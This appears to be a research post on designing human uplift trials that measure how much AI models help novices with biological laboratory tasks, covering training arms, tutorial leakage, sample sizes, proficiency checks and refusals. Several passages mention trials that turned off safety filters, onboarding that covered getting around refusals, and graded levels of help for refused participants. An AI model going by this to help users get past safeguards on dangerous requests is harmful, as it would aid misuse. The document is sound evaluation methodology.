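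The evidence that checking a model's output matters is stronger than the evidence that it can be taught quickly. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Access to the model helped on average, but the gains went mostly to people who were good at eliciting, filtering and verifying its output. Others gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who benefited. This fits Expert L's prediction that people new to AI would get little uplift. But the study didn't randomly assign skill with the model, so something else, such as patience, could explain the difference. The paper recommends short training for people who lack this skill, which is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it.

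The most direct evidence on over-reliance comes from another trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its doctors had all completed a 20-hour AI course. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions from ChatGPT or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the 44 doctors chose to consult the model, and those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. The course therefore didn't fully protect them from the model's mistakes, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm, left it unchanged or made it worse.

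Trust seems to depend on what a course teaches. Doctors in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* rated AI as more accurate after a course on using it. In the LLMimic experiment, average trust instead fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. Fan and colleagues think this may be because the tutorial and the video both discussed AI's limits. More trust would probably have helped the law students who didn't use a helpful model, but it may have hurt the consultants when GPT-4 was wrong.

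### How far the findings carry over to long, adversarial tasks

The tasks in these experiments took minutes or hours, and many participants already knew the subject. A novice in a misuse trial may spend weeks on a laboratory task that cannot be mentioned in any tutorial.

The finding about adoption probably carries over best to uplift trials. However, participants with eight weeks and few other sources of help are likely to try the model eventually, so a tutorial would make less difference to adoption than it did in a single exam. Where volunteers do ignore the model, training corrects an error in the estimate, because a motivated actor who has decided to use AI wouldn't ignore it.

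The small gains from better requests are harder to extrapolate to long tasks. A long task offers hundreds of chances to use a prompting habit, so small improvements could add up, but it also gives untrained participants time to discover the same habits alone. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger, and none of them compared a course as long as Active Site's four-hour tutorial with no course on a task lasting weeks.

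Over-reliance could matter either more or less in a long task, depending on whether people find out about their mistakes. Suppose that making the glowing bacteria takes five steps, all of which have to work. Training raises the chance of success on four of them from 90% to 93%, but lowers it from 70% to 60% on the fifth, where the model gives bad advice. With one attempt at each step, the chances of finishing are:

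- Untrained: 0.90⁴ × 0.70 = 46%
- Trained: 0.93⁴ × 0.60 = 45%

A trial would find that training had no effect, even though it had helped with four steps out of five. Now suppose participants can tell from a blank plate that the fifth step has failed, and can retry it once with the same odds. Their chance of passing it rises to 91% without training and 84% with it. The overall success rates become 60% and 63%, which puts the trained group ahead.

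The consultants submitted one recommendation and never learned that it was wrong. Laboratory and hacking tasks often show participants that something has failed, as a blank plate does, which should make misplaced trust less harmful. On the other hand, the consultants and doctors could check the model's advice against years of professional knowledge, and some of them still went wrong. Novices can't do that, so mistakes that show up late, or not at all, could be worse in an uplift trial than in these experiments.

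Comparing the two main physician trials gives designers almost no guidance on how much training to provide for either long or short tasks. LLMimic is relevant mainly as a warning that a tutorial can raise literacy scores without being shown to improve work.

The evidence is thinnest on whether training helps people deal with a model's safeguards. The consultants, students and doctors were asking for help with legitimate work, and none of these experiments tested whether training helps people whose requests a model refuses. The closest evidence comes from the trial that gave doctors deliberately flawed advice, where 20 hours of training was not enough to protect them from it. Participants in an uplift trial would face much the same situation if a model's safeguards led it to give subtly wrong answers to dangerous questions.

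## Deciding which arms to train, and when

A trial can train nobody, only the AI arm, everyone, or a random half of each arm. The same model and tutorial can produce a different uplift figure under each design, because each compares different groups. Participants can have AI only, training only, both or neither, and most trials include only two of these four groups.

| Design | How to calculate uplift | What the figure means |
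|---|---|---|
| Train nobody | AI only − neither | What access adds for people with the skills they already have |
| Train the AI arm only | Both − neither | What access and training add together |
| Train everyone before random assignment | Both − training only | What access adds for trained people |
| Randomize training separately from AI access | Either of the differences above, since all four groups exist | Also shows whether training changes uplift |

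### What each design can and can't measure

A trial without training needs the fewest assumptions because its arms differ only in AI access. Its uplift estimate is therefore right on average for people like the participants. A motivated actor might still get much more from the model than the participants did. In the trial Zhang reported, novices who could use models averaged 25% on a test of molecular biology, while models working alone scored 49%.

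Training only the AI arm takes less staff time, because it leaves out people who won't use the lesson. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues did this in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants had to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution, with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The AI group first took a brief tutorial on how to use the assistant and give it enough context. Scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among more educated ones. Some of that gain may have come from the tutorial, and there is no way to tell how much from this experiment. But the practice exercise was deliberately simple and unrelated to the business problem, so it probably didn't teach people how to solve that problem.

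Training only the AI arm after random assignment has two other weaknesses. Staff know they are teaching the AI arm, so an enthusiastic teacher can give it extra help. The tutorial also gives that arm another chance to quit, and the people who stay may be more patient than those in the other arm. The tutorial doesn't seem to have caused extra dropout in Argentina, where 64% of the AI group and 66% of the control group finished, but one lasting several hours might.

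Training everyone before random assignment avoids both problems. Staff can't favour an arm because nobody has been assigned to one yet, and anyone who dislikes the lesson leaves before the groups are formed, so their leaving can't unbalance them. Staff can also test proficiency at the end of the training and use the scores to spread skilled users evenly between the arms. Hong and colleagues trained everyone first. But this leaves no untrained participants in the trial, so the result can't show whether the training made any difference.

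Randomizing training separately from AI access does show that. Staff randomly choose who takes the tutorial, then who gets AI, ideally keeping the second assignment secret until the tutorial is over. Comparing people who get only training with people who get neither training nor AI shows whether the tutorial helps without AI, which it shouldn't. The experiments with consultants and law students couldn't check this because they had no group with training but no AI. The untrained half should spend the same amount of time on something unrelated, and staff need to stop trained participants from passing on tips. The main drawback is that this design requires many participants.

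Another way to treat both conditions equally is to have the same person do some tasks with AI and others without. Ten of Zhang's participants alternated like this. Any training at the start would then reach both conditions, but people may carry what they learn from the model into the tasks they do without it. The design therefore suits sets of separate questions better than one long laboratory project.

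### How hints in a tutorial turn into uplift

The most direct advice on which arms to train comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers benchmarks, but an appendix on uplift studies summarizes interviews with several people who had run them. For safety tests of a model's maximal capability, most interviewees thought that participants should get AI training, already be familiar with AI tools, or both. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues warn that training only the AI arm may leak subject knowledge to it, and suggest training both arms to avoid this.

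The interviewees' preference for training is only expert opinion, but the argument about leakage rests on simple arithmetic. Imagine a harder version of the trial with the glowing bacteria, in which 10% of untrained controls succeed and AI adds 10 percentage points. The tutorial's worked example happens to be about a failed bacterial culture, and the hints in it add 6 points for anyone who takes the lesson. To keep things simple, suppose that the tutorial does nothing for people's skill with AI. The success rates are:

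| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 10% | 20% |
| Tutorial | 16% | 26% |

If staff train only the AI arm, they find an uplift of 26 − 10 = 16 points. If they train both arms, they find 26 − 16 = 10 points, which is what the model adds. The 6-point difference comes from microbiology that the staff taught by accident.

Training both arms gives the right answer here because the two effects add, but they might not. If the model would have given participants some of the same hints anyway, the tutorial might add only 2 points in the AI arm. That arm would then reach 22%, and a trial that trained both arms would measure an uplift of 22 − 16 = 6 points, which is too low. If the hints instead help participants work out what to ask the model, they might add 9 points, and the measured uplift would be 29 − 16 = 13 points, which is too high.

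Even when the effects of AI and the hints add, leakage distorts the ratio between the arms' success rates. Without hints, AI doubles the success rate, from 10% to 20%. With hints in both arms, the rate goes from 16% to 26%, a ratio of only 1.6. A trial that reports uplift as a ratio would therefore understate it, even though the difference in percentage points would be correct. Training both arms is therefore a useful backup, but staff should still remove the hints.

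In theory, it is safe to train only the AI arm if the lesson contains no hints, because the lesson would not help controls anyway. The result would still combine the effects of access and training, but that is roughly what designers want to know about a motivated actor. But nobody can confirm that the lesson contained no hints without testing it on people who have no AI. For a trial that will inform a release decision, I would not be persuaded by assurances about the lesson's content alone.

 

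### What training costs the control arm

Training everyone means teaching half the participants to use a tool and then taking it away. Controls may be disappointed and stop trying, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is. If disappointment lowered the trained controls' success rate from 16% to 13% in the example above, measured uplift would rise from 10 points to 13. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also describes the opposite reaction, in which controls work harder to prove they can do without AI, which reduces measured uplift.

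Hong and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring about disappointment among controls. Twelve of the 76 controls dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of the 77 people with AI, and the two arms reported similar effort and frustration. Controls did become more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them. But all the controls were trained, so we can't tell from the trial whether the training affected how they felt.

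The more serious problem is probably that training tempts control participants to use AI during the trial. After an AI course, they know what a model could do for them and how to get it to do so, and they can usually open one at home. In the example, suppose 13% of controls secretly use AI and gain the full 10 points from it. The control arm's success rate rises by 1.3 points, and measured uplift falls from 10 points to 8.7.

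That 13% is the share of controls whom Cruces and colleagues judged to have broken the rules, even though none had taken the tutorial. The researchers recorded when participants left the page and saved a copy of their answers every minute. They found direct evidence of AI use, such as pasted pieces of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of controls. Another 7% had left the page and then added a suspiciously large block of text. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only 4 of the 76 trained controls (5%) reported using AI for help, all of them occasionally. This lower rate doesn't show that training reduces cheating, because Hong and colleagues relied on people to admit it, supervised participants in person, and blocked AI tools on both the laptops and the network.

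Other trials combine technical checks with incentives. The platform in Zhang's trial logged every use of its models, though it couldn't detect use elsewhere. Most participants on the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, list several more methods from their interviews with practitioners:

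- lending participants restricted laptops
- scheduling the two arms at different times
- holding an "amnesty" after the trial, when people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty

Bonuses make volunteers try harder, as a motivated actor would, but they also give the control group a reason to use AI. A trial that pays bonuses therefore needs stronger monitoring than one that pays by the hour.

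Some practitioners also remove rule-breakers from the data. This is risky because the controls who cheat may be the most determined ones, and removing them would then make the control arm look weaker and uplift look larger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping everyone in their assigned arm for the main analysis and adding a separate estimate that accounts for who actually used AI. Hong and colleagues included the four controls who broke the rules in their main analysis, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusions.

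Staff can make the rules easier to accept by promising control participants access to the AI after the trial. In a study in Argentina, 62% of the control group wanted to see the tutorial and try the assistant when researchers offered this at the end.

The wasted time matters less in a long trial. Training 76 controls for four hours each takes 304 hours in total, but it adds less than 3% to the 156 hours each participant in that trial was due to spend in the laboratory. In a 20-minute online experiment, even a short tutorial would take up much of the session. Controls could instead get an equally long lesson on searching the internet, which they can use. The trial would then compare trained AI users with trained searchers. That seems a reasonable comparison for a motivated actor, who would presumably get better at searching if AI were unavailable, but the search lesson could also leak hints.

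### How many people it takes to test whether training changes uplift

A trial that randomizes training separately can estimate the average uplift across trained and untrained people (a main effect) and the change in uplift that training causes (an interaction). The interaction is much harder to measure, and the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why.

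Suppose that *N* people are split equally among the four groups, and that results in every group have the same standard deviation, σ. (This is only roughly true of success rates.) The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. Average uplift compares the *N*/2 people who have AI with the *N*/2 who don't:

standard error = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

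To find the change in uplift, analysts calculate uplift for trained people and subtract uplift for untrained people. That involves four groups of *N*/4, each of which adds its own error:

standard error = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The error is twice as large. Because it shrinks with the square root of *N*, halving it takes four times as many people. If the change in uplift is also only half as large as the average uplift, the error has to halve again, which takes another four times as many, or 16 times in total. In general:

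sample multiplier = (2 × average uplift ÷ change in uplift)²

Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 150 people for a 90% chance of detecting the uplift they expected, which was roughly 20 percentage points. Starting from that number:

| Uplift if untrained | Uplift if trained | Change | Multiplier | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40 points | 40 points | 1 | 150 |
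| 10 points | 30 points | 20 points | 4 | 600 |
| 15 points | 25 points | 10 points | 16 | 2,400 |

The rule of thumb that testing for a difference between groups takes four times as many people therefore assumes a tutorial effective enough to triple uplift, from 10 points to 30. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly warns that if an effect is 70% smaller in one group than in another, an experiment that needed 100 people to detect the larger effect needs 800 to detect the difference.

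The multiplier varies widely across the experiments on short courses, assuming that their training would have had no effect on people without AI. On the shoe-marketing task, GPT-4 added 1.30 points to untrained consultants' scores and 1.48 to trained consultants' scores. The average is 1.39 and the difference is 0.18, so the multiplier is about 240, and a sample of 150 people would have to grow to roughly 36,000. For the law students, access added about zero grade points without training and 0.27 with it, so the multiplier is 1. Designers can't know in advance which case their trial will resemble.

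Even 150 people may be too few to start with. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of controls and 40% of the AI arm would complete the main sequence of tasks, but only 9 of the 153 participants did. Too few people succeeded at the later tasks to test whether previous experience with language models changed the effect of AI, so Hong and colleagues tested this only for growing cells. They found no clear evidence that it did (p = 0.12), but the sample was too small to show much about whether experience matters.

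Running the test anyway with too few people can mislead. Gelman calculates that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such a trial finds a statistically significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

### Comparing trained and untrained users who all have AI

If designers mainly want to know whether a tutorial works, they can give everyone AI and randomly assign half to take the tutorial. This compares only two groups, so the standard error is 2σ/√N again. Detecting a 20-point gain from training takes about 150 people instead of 600, and a 10-point gain takes about 600 instead of 2,400.

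The saving comes from leaving out the people without AI, but without them staff can't distinguish better use of the model from leaked hints. In the leakage example, they would find a gain of 26 − 20 = 6 points and might conclude that the tutorial had worked, when it had taught nobody to use AI. A short quiz on the subject before and after the lesson would help to catch this. If people know more microbiology after an AI tutorial, staff need to rewrite the tutorial.

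Designers who also want an uplift figure can add a group of untrained AI users to a trial that trains everyone. With 75 people in each of the three groups, the trial would need 225 people. Comparing the trained AI users with the trained controls gives the uplift, and comparing them with the untrained AI users gives the effect of training, provided that effect is large. Adding 75 people to a laboratory trial could be too expensive. Designers could then test the tutorial online beforehand, on a task like the one in Argentina, which took participants 21 minutes on average and paid them at most about $18 in gift cards on top of their usual panel rewards. A gain on a short online task might not carry over to weeks in a laboratory, but a test with several hundred people could at least show whether the tutorial improves anything before staff build a trial around it.

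## Writing the tutorial and the practice tasks

Few trials have published enough about their tutorials for anyone to copy them. Active Site's laboratory trial is the best documented, because Hong and colleagues described both what they taught participants about AI and how participants then used it.

### The Active Site tutorial and its results

Between June and August 2025, 153 novices came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave them no protocols, and the list of supplies included things they didn't need. Participants in the AI arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

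Both arms took the four-hour introduction to language models, in which participants worked at their own pace through interactive exercises. These covered getting a model to look at images and read documents, and guarding against hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The scenarios were generic but close to biology, and participants also got written guides to prompting.

The lesson was vendor-neutral, meaning it taught features common to all three companies' models. This suited the trial because people could switch between models, and two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived partway through. But a vendor-neutral lesson can't show people exactly where to click.

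The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without. The full results, rounded for some tasks in Active Site's own summary, were:

| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
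| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

Cell culture gives the best evidence of a benefit. The 13.5-point gap could be chance (one-sided p = 0.059), but people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the models may have helped somewhat, and a very large effect is unlikely.

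Many participants seem to have used the models less than they could have. The AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to the usage logs, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though the tutorial had covered images and a photograph is an obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. That figure may be too high, because the image upload logs left out Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

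### Whether more training would have helped

Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model well may take more prompting expertise than participants had after four hours of lessons, and that future studies could train people more intensively and more often. This is plausible, but participants who used the models more didn't clearly do better, which seems to be evidence against it.

Among people with AI, each standard deviation of extra use per session went with 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For someone starting at the AI arm's average success rate of 68.8%, that would mean:

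- Odds of success on average: 0.688 ÷ 0.312 = 2.2
- Odds with heavier use: 2.2 × 1.39 = 3.1, or a 75% chance of success
- Range that fits the data: 61% to 86%

The same calculation for image uploads gives 68%, with a range from 57% to 77%. These ranges are too wide to show that heavier use made no difference. The comparison also wasn't randomized. Participants who were stuck probably asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from asking. Counts of tokens or images also don't measure the quality of the questions.

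The analysis also covers only cell culture, where skill with AI may have mattered least, since participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for it. Cloning was harder. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, so although people with AI requested their first materials sooner than controls did, they were no more likely to request the right ones. Checking the models' answers more carefully might have helped, but participants might also have recognized a wrong answer and still been unable to get a right one.

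The results on previous experience don't support more training either. In the AI arm, people who reported more experience with language models had slightly lower odds of success at cell culture, while in the control arm they had slightly higher odds. If anything, experienced users got less uplift, the opposite of what Expert L predicted. But the trial was too small to settle this, and people may be poor judges of their own experience. OpenAI also found no effect of previous use on accuracy in its trial with 100 participants, but that comparison was small too.

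It is reasonable to guess that participants needed more training, but the trial's data neither confirm this nor rule it out. The data do give some reason to doubt that a tutorial should aim simply to make people use the model more. The METR post's author, who helped run the trial, thinks more data are needed to learn whether uploading images helps. Designers therefore have no good reason yet to extend a four-hour lesson to eight hours. It makes more sense to find out whether the first four hours change what people do.

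### Onboarding in other misuse trials

Other trials have prepared participants in very different ways. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of researchers at RAND played attackers and wrote plans, which experts then scored. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar exercise at Meta with pairs of participants. Neither trial found a significant benefit from AI.

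| Trial | Participants and time | Help with using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks | Four-hour tutorial and written guides, for both arms |
| OpenAI | 50 biology experts and 50 students, one session of up to five hours | Lesson, time to try the models and live questions, for both arms; length not reported |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three, up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | Two-page guide for every team, with or without AI; ideally one experienced AI user per team |
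| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Teams of two, six hours | Models with web search, code execution and hundreds of preloaded papers |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices, about three days per attempt | Tutorial not reported; expert help with prompts for people who got stuck |

OpenAI's lesson covered common failures, including hallucinations, and useful requests, such as asking the model for evidence or telling it to say when it doesn't know. RAND's two pages covered how to hold a conversation with a model, how it tracks context and how to set its standing instructions. Both included some material on getting around refusals.

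Instead of teaching everyone, a trial could put an experienced AI user on each team, as Mouton and colleagues suggested. This suits a trial about a group of attackers, who could divide up the work, but not one about somebody acting alone. Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams to explore how people's existing knowledge affected the help they got from AI. The members of one were highly experienced with language models but lacked experience in biology or operations. We can't learn much from a single team, because Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between team members probably mattered far more than access to a model.

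The Los Alamos pilot shows what can happen when staff help people during the task instead of before it. Ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

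When participants got stuck, an expert in the subject offered help, for instance by working with them on another prompt. The experts tried not to give away the next step, but they were still coaching participants and knew the answer. Controls also got brief guidance when they could go no further. The researchers acknowledge that, because of this help, the high success rate without AI doesn't show how hard the task is. The help was acceptable in a pilot meant to find out where people struggle, but it would be a serious flaw in a trial meant to estimate uplift.

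The pilot's observations are more useful to a tutorial writer than its scores. The researchers gave volunteers only general instructions on using an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It distracted them and repeatedly mentioned a red button on laboratory equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the button problem, but some participants found its answers so detailed that reading them slowed their work.

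### Choosing which skills to teach

The list of skills to teach should be based on the target user. If that user is a motivated actor with months of practice, staff can recruit a few people who use AI heavily but know nothing about the subject being measured. Staff then watch these people and some ordinary volunteers attempt the same harmless problem, and write down what the heavy users do differently. The tutorial should teach whichever of those habits a person could learn without a teacher.

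Problems in earlier trials suggest where to look:

| Problem | Skill to practise |
|---|---|
| Many Active Site participants apparently never sent a picture | Photographing a problem and asking a specific question about it |
| Models suggested wrong DNA sequences and supplies | Checking exact details against a source other than the model |
| ChatGPT described a button that didn't exist | Naming the equipment and correcting the model's picture of it |
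| Long answers slowed people down | Asking for just the next step |
| Some people hardly used the models at all | Noticing when a question is worth asking |

Advice on prompting goes out of date. OpenAI's lesson recommended asking GPT-4 to show its work step by step, which probably adds little with newer models that reason before they answer. Staff should try each piece of advice on the model used in the trial and drop whatever makes no difference.

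Delegating to agents deserves more time than it would have in 2025, because models can now work alone on much longer jobs. The Los Alamos researchers encouraged participants to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, an early agent that searches the web and writes a report. A practised user in late 2026 would delegate far more. In the invented trial with the glowing bacteria, she might have one agent compare every protocol that fits the stockroom list while she is at the bench, and have a second agent check the first one's work for mistakes.

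A lesson on delegation should cover how to brief an agent and how to check what comes back. A good brief includes the goal, the supplies and time available, the sources to trust, and the points at which the agent should stop and ask. Checking is harder, because nobody will verify every line of a long report. Suppose a report makes 40 factual claims and four are wrong. Checking five at random gives only a 43% chance of catching at least one error, and checking ten raises that to 70%. The lesson should instead teach participants to find the few claims that would ruin the work if false, and to check those first.

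### Choosing practice tasks

A practice task should require the same habits as the measured task but be on an unrelated subject. Someone who knows the measured task can list its general features, such as "the result is visible" or "most of the supplies are irrelevant". A second person, who doesn't know the subject, then writes an exercise with those features. The first person reads the exercise and removes anything that would help with the measured task.

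Exercises on subjects far from biology carry less risk of domain leakage, but participants are also less likely to connect the lesson with their work. Someone who learns to photograph a failed loaf may not think of photographing a blank bacterial plate. At Active Site, the tutorial covered images and many people still didn't send any, which suggests that this risk is real. Staff can reduce it by repeating each habit in two or three unrelated subjects, so that participants learn, for example, to photograph any unexplained failure. That seems safer than moving the exercises closer to biology.

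In one possible task, each participant gets a piece of crochet that should be square but came out nearly twice as tall as it is wide. They also get a ruler, a 40-page pattern booklet, a price list for hooks and yarn, and a note in which the maker mentions that she learned to crochet from American videos. The participant has 30 minutes, with access to the model and the internet, to explain what went wrong and correct the first three rows of the pattern.

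The booklet is British, and "double crochet" in British patterns is a shorter stitch than in American ones. The maker used the taller American stitch. A hook that was too big, the obvious wrong answer, would have made the piece wider as well. A participant who just types "why did my crochet come out wrong?" can get only a list of possible causes. To find the right one, the participant has to give the model the measurements, the booklet and the note.

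To test checking, staff also hand out a printed answer from a model that contains one false statement. Participants have to find it. The scoring rule is:

| What the participant does | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the cause (a British pattern read as an American one) | 3 |
| Rules out the main alternative (the width is right, so the hook was not too big) | 2 |
| Corrects all three rows of the pattern (1 point for two rows) | 2 |
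| Buys nothing from the price list, since no purchase would help | 1 |
| Marks the false statement in the printed answer and no true ones | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** |

Most of the points are for results, because giving points for uploading a photograph would teach participants to upload one even when they didn't need to. Staff should ask beforehand whether participants already crochet, since those who do need a different task.

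### A half-day timetable

A four-hour session, the same length as Active Site's, could look like this:

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Try a short problem with the model, without any instruction |
| 0:20–0:50 | Practise describing a goal and situation, then following up |
| 0:50–1:35 | Do the crochet task and compare the result with a model solution |
| 1:35–1:45 | Break |
| 1:45–2:15 | Find the errors in a set of AI answers |
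| 2:15–2:55 | Brief an agent, let it work and check its report |
| 2:55–3:05 | Break |
| 3:05–3:45 | Take the proficiency check |
| 3:45–4:00 | Read the written guide and ask about the interface |

The first 20 minutes give staff a record of how participants used the model before anyone taught them. All participants should see the same solution to the crochet task, because individual feedback from a teacher would be coaching. At the end, staff can answer questions about the interface but should decline to discuss the measured task.

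### Piloting the session

Staff should pilot the session on people from the same pool as the participants and watch them work. A small pilot is enough to find common problems. If an instruction confuses one person in five, the chance that it confuses at least one of ten pilot users is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With five users, the chance is 67%. A pilot this small can't show that the tutorial improves performance. That would take a larger randomized test, like the online one suggested earlier.

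The pilot also needs to use the same version of the model as the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes them as two configurations of a single model with different safeguards, so one might refuse an exercise that works on the other. If participants will use an agent in the trial, they should practise with the same tools and limits on how long it can run.

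### Setting a proficiency check

As the Navy robotics course showed, a quiz on general knowledge of AI makes a poor proficiency check. Such quizzes also go out of date quickly. Bogart and colleagues found that an existing test still classed proving mathematical theorems as something humans do better than AI. The course's scenario questions looked more promising, but trainees took them only after the training, so nobody knows whether it improved their scores. On a third practical task, collecting and labelling images, the general test predicted performance slightly better than the scenario questions (correlations of 0.51 and 0.39).

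A small piece of real work with the trial's own model avoids most of these problems. Staff could reuse the scoring rule for the crochet task with a new subject, such as a paper glider that always turns left. They should first try the new task on three groups:

- **Practised AI users.** Most of them should pass. If the target user has months of experience, staff can set the pass mark at the score that about 80% of this group reach.
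- **People who have hardly used AI.** Most should fail before the tutorial. If they pass, the model is doing all the work from a simple request and the check is too easy.
- **People with only the internet.** If they do as well as the practised AI users, the check is measuring general problem-solving.

The check has to take place before random assignment, so that excluding people who fail can't unbalance the arms.

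### What to do with people who fail

Staff can exclude people who fail the check, give them more practice and a second chance, or keep them in the trial and record their scores. The best choice depends partly on how accurate the check is. In the version of the invented trial described earlier, half of the 200 volunteers are skilled with AI and gain 30 points from it, while the rest gain nothing. Suppose that 90% of the skilled people pass the check, and 20% of the unskilled people pass by luck.

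| Policy | Skilled people admitted | Unskilled people admitted | Expected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 100 | 100 | 15 points |
| Admit those who pass | 90 | 20 | 24.5 points |
| Allow one retake, with no extra teaching | 99 | 36 | 22 points |

Even an imperfect check brings the result much closer to the 30 points that a skilled user would get. But if 110 of 200 people pass, the institute would have to test about 364 volunteers to fill 200 places. Allowing a retake cuts that to about 300 but lets in more people who pass by luck. A retake makes more sense after another hour of practice and with a new task, since some people will then pass because they have learned something.

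For a laboratory trial about a motivated actor, the best policy is probably to offer one retake after extra practice and exclude anyone who fails twice, because places are expensive. The Active Site trial cost an average of about $12,400 per participant, though much of that was fixed costs. An online trial can afford to keep everyone, specify in advance that its main analysis covers those who passed, and report the others separately. Comparing the two groups also provides some evidence on whether the check predicts uplift. A trial about typical users shouldn't exclude anyone for lacking skills that the public also lacks.

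Excluding people who fail may also leave participants who are better at solving problems generally, which would help them without AI too. In the Active Site trial, scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, while token use and image uploads did not. Reports should therefore include how many people failed and how they differed from those who passed.

### Scheduling refreshers

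In a trial that lasts weeks, people may forget a habit before they first need it. Someone who learns to check an agent's report in week one might not delegate anything until week four. Twenty minutes of practice a week would take up less than 2% of the 20 hours a week that Active Site participants were due to spend in the laboratory. The control group could spend the same time practising internet search.

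Refreshers should follow a fixed schedule and use the same exercises for everyone in the arm. If staff read participants' conversations and write a refresher about the problems they find, they are coaching people on the measured task, even if the exercise is on an unrelated topic. A new model is a good reason for an extra session, provided staff decide before the trial what would trigger one and what it would cover. That session can cover just the interface changes and one practice task with the new model.

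## Deciding what help participants get when the model refuses

Even a well-trained participant can get stuck on a refusal, whether the model declines to answer or a filter blocks the answer. Staff need to decide before the trial what participants can do about refusals, because help that staff improvise on the day is coaching, and some participants will get more of it than others.

How much help participants should get when the model refuses depends on what the trial is meant to measure. A developer may want to know what people can do with the product as released, safeguards included, or what the model could help them do if the safeguards failed. If a dangerous model has excellent safeguards, a trial of the first kind will find little uplift and a trial of the second kind will find a lot.

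A model has less reason to refuse questions about glowing bacteria than questions about a pathogen. A trial that gives participants the released product and a harmless task may therefore come close to measuring the model's underlying capability, whatever the trial's designers intended, but it can't show that the safeguards would stop an attacker. Models may still refuse harmless questions that look dangerous, which is more likely in a trial with virus-related tasks like Active Site's.

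### Four levels of help

| Help with refusals | What the trial measures | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | The released product, used by people who may give up easily | It understates what a persistent user would get |
| General advice on stating a request clearly | The released product, used by people who can clear up a misunderstanding | Readers may mistake it for a test of how strong the safeguards are |
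| Specialist help | The released product, used with expert support | It depends on the specialist, who may also help with the task itself |
| Safeguards removed | The capability beneath the product | It overstates what the released product offers, and the altered model may perform worse |

To see how much the choice can matter, suppose the model responds to questions about the glowing bacteria as it would to questions about a pathogen. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 people in the AI arm are refused help that matters for the task, and that people who get the model's full help gain 20 percentage points while the rest gain nothing.

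| Help with refusals | Refused people who still get full help | Total who get full help | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 20 of 50 | 70 | 14 points |
| General advice | 30 of 50 | 80 | 16 points |
| Specialist help | 45 of 50 | 95 | 19 points |
| Safeguards removed | Nobody is refused | 100 | 20 points |

All four results would be correct. But a reader who saw only "14 points" couldn't tell whether the model was capable of little help or the safeguards had kept it from giving more.

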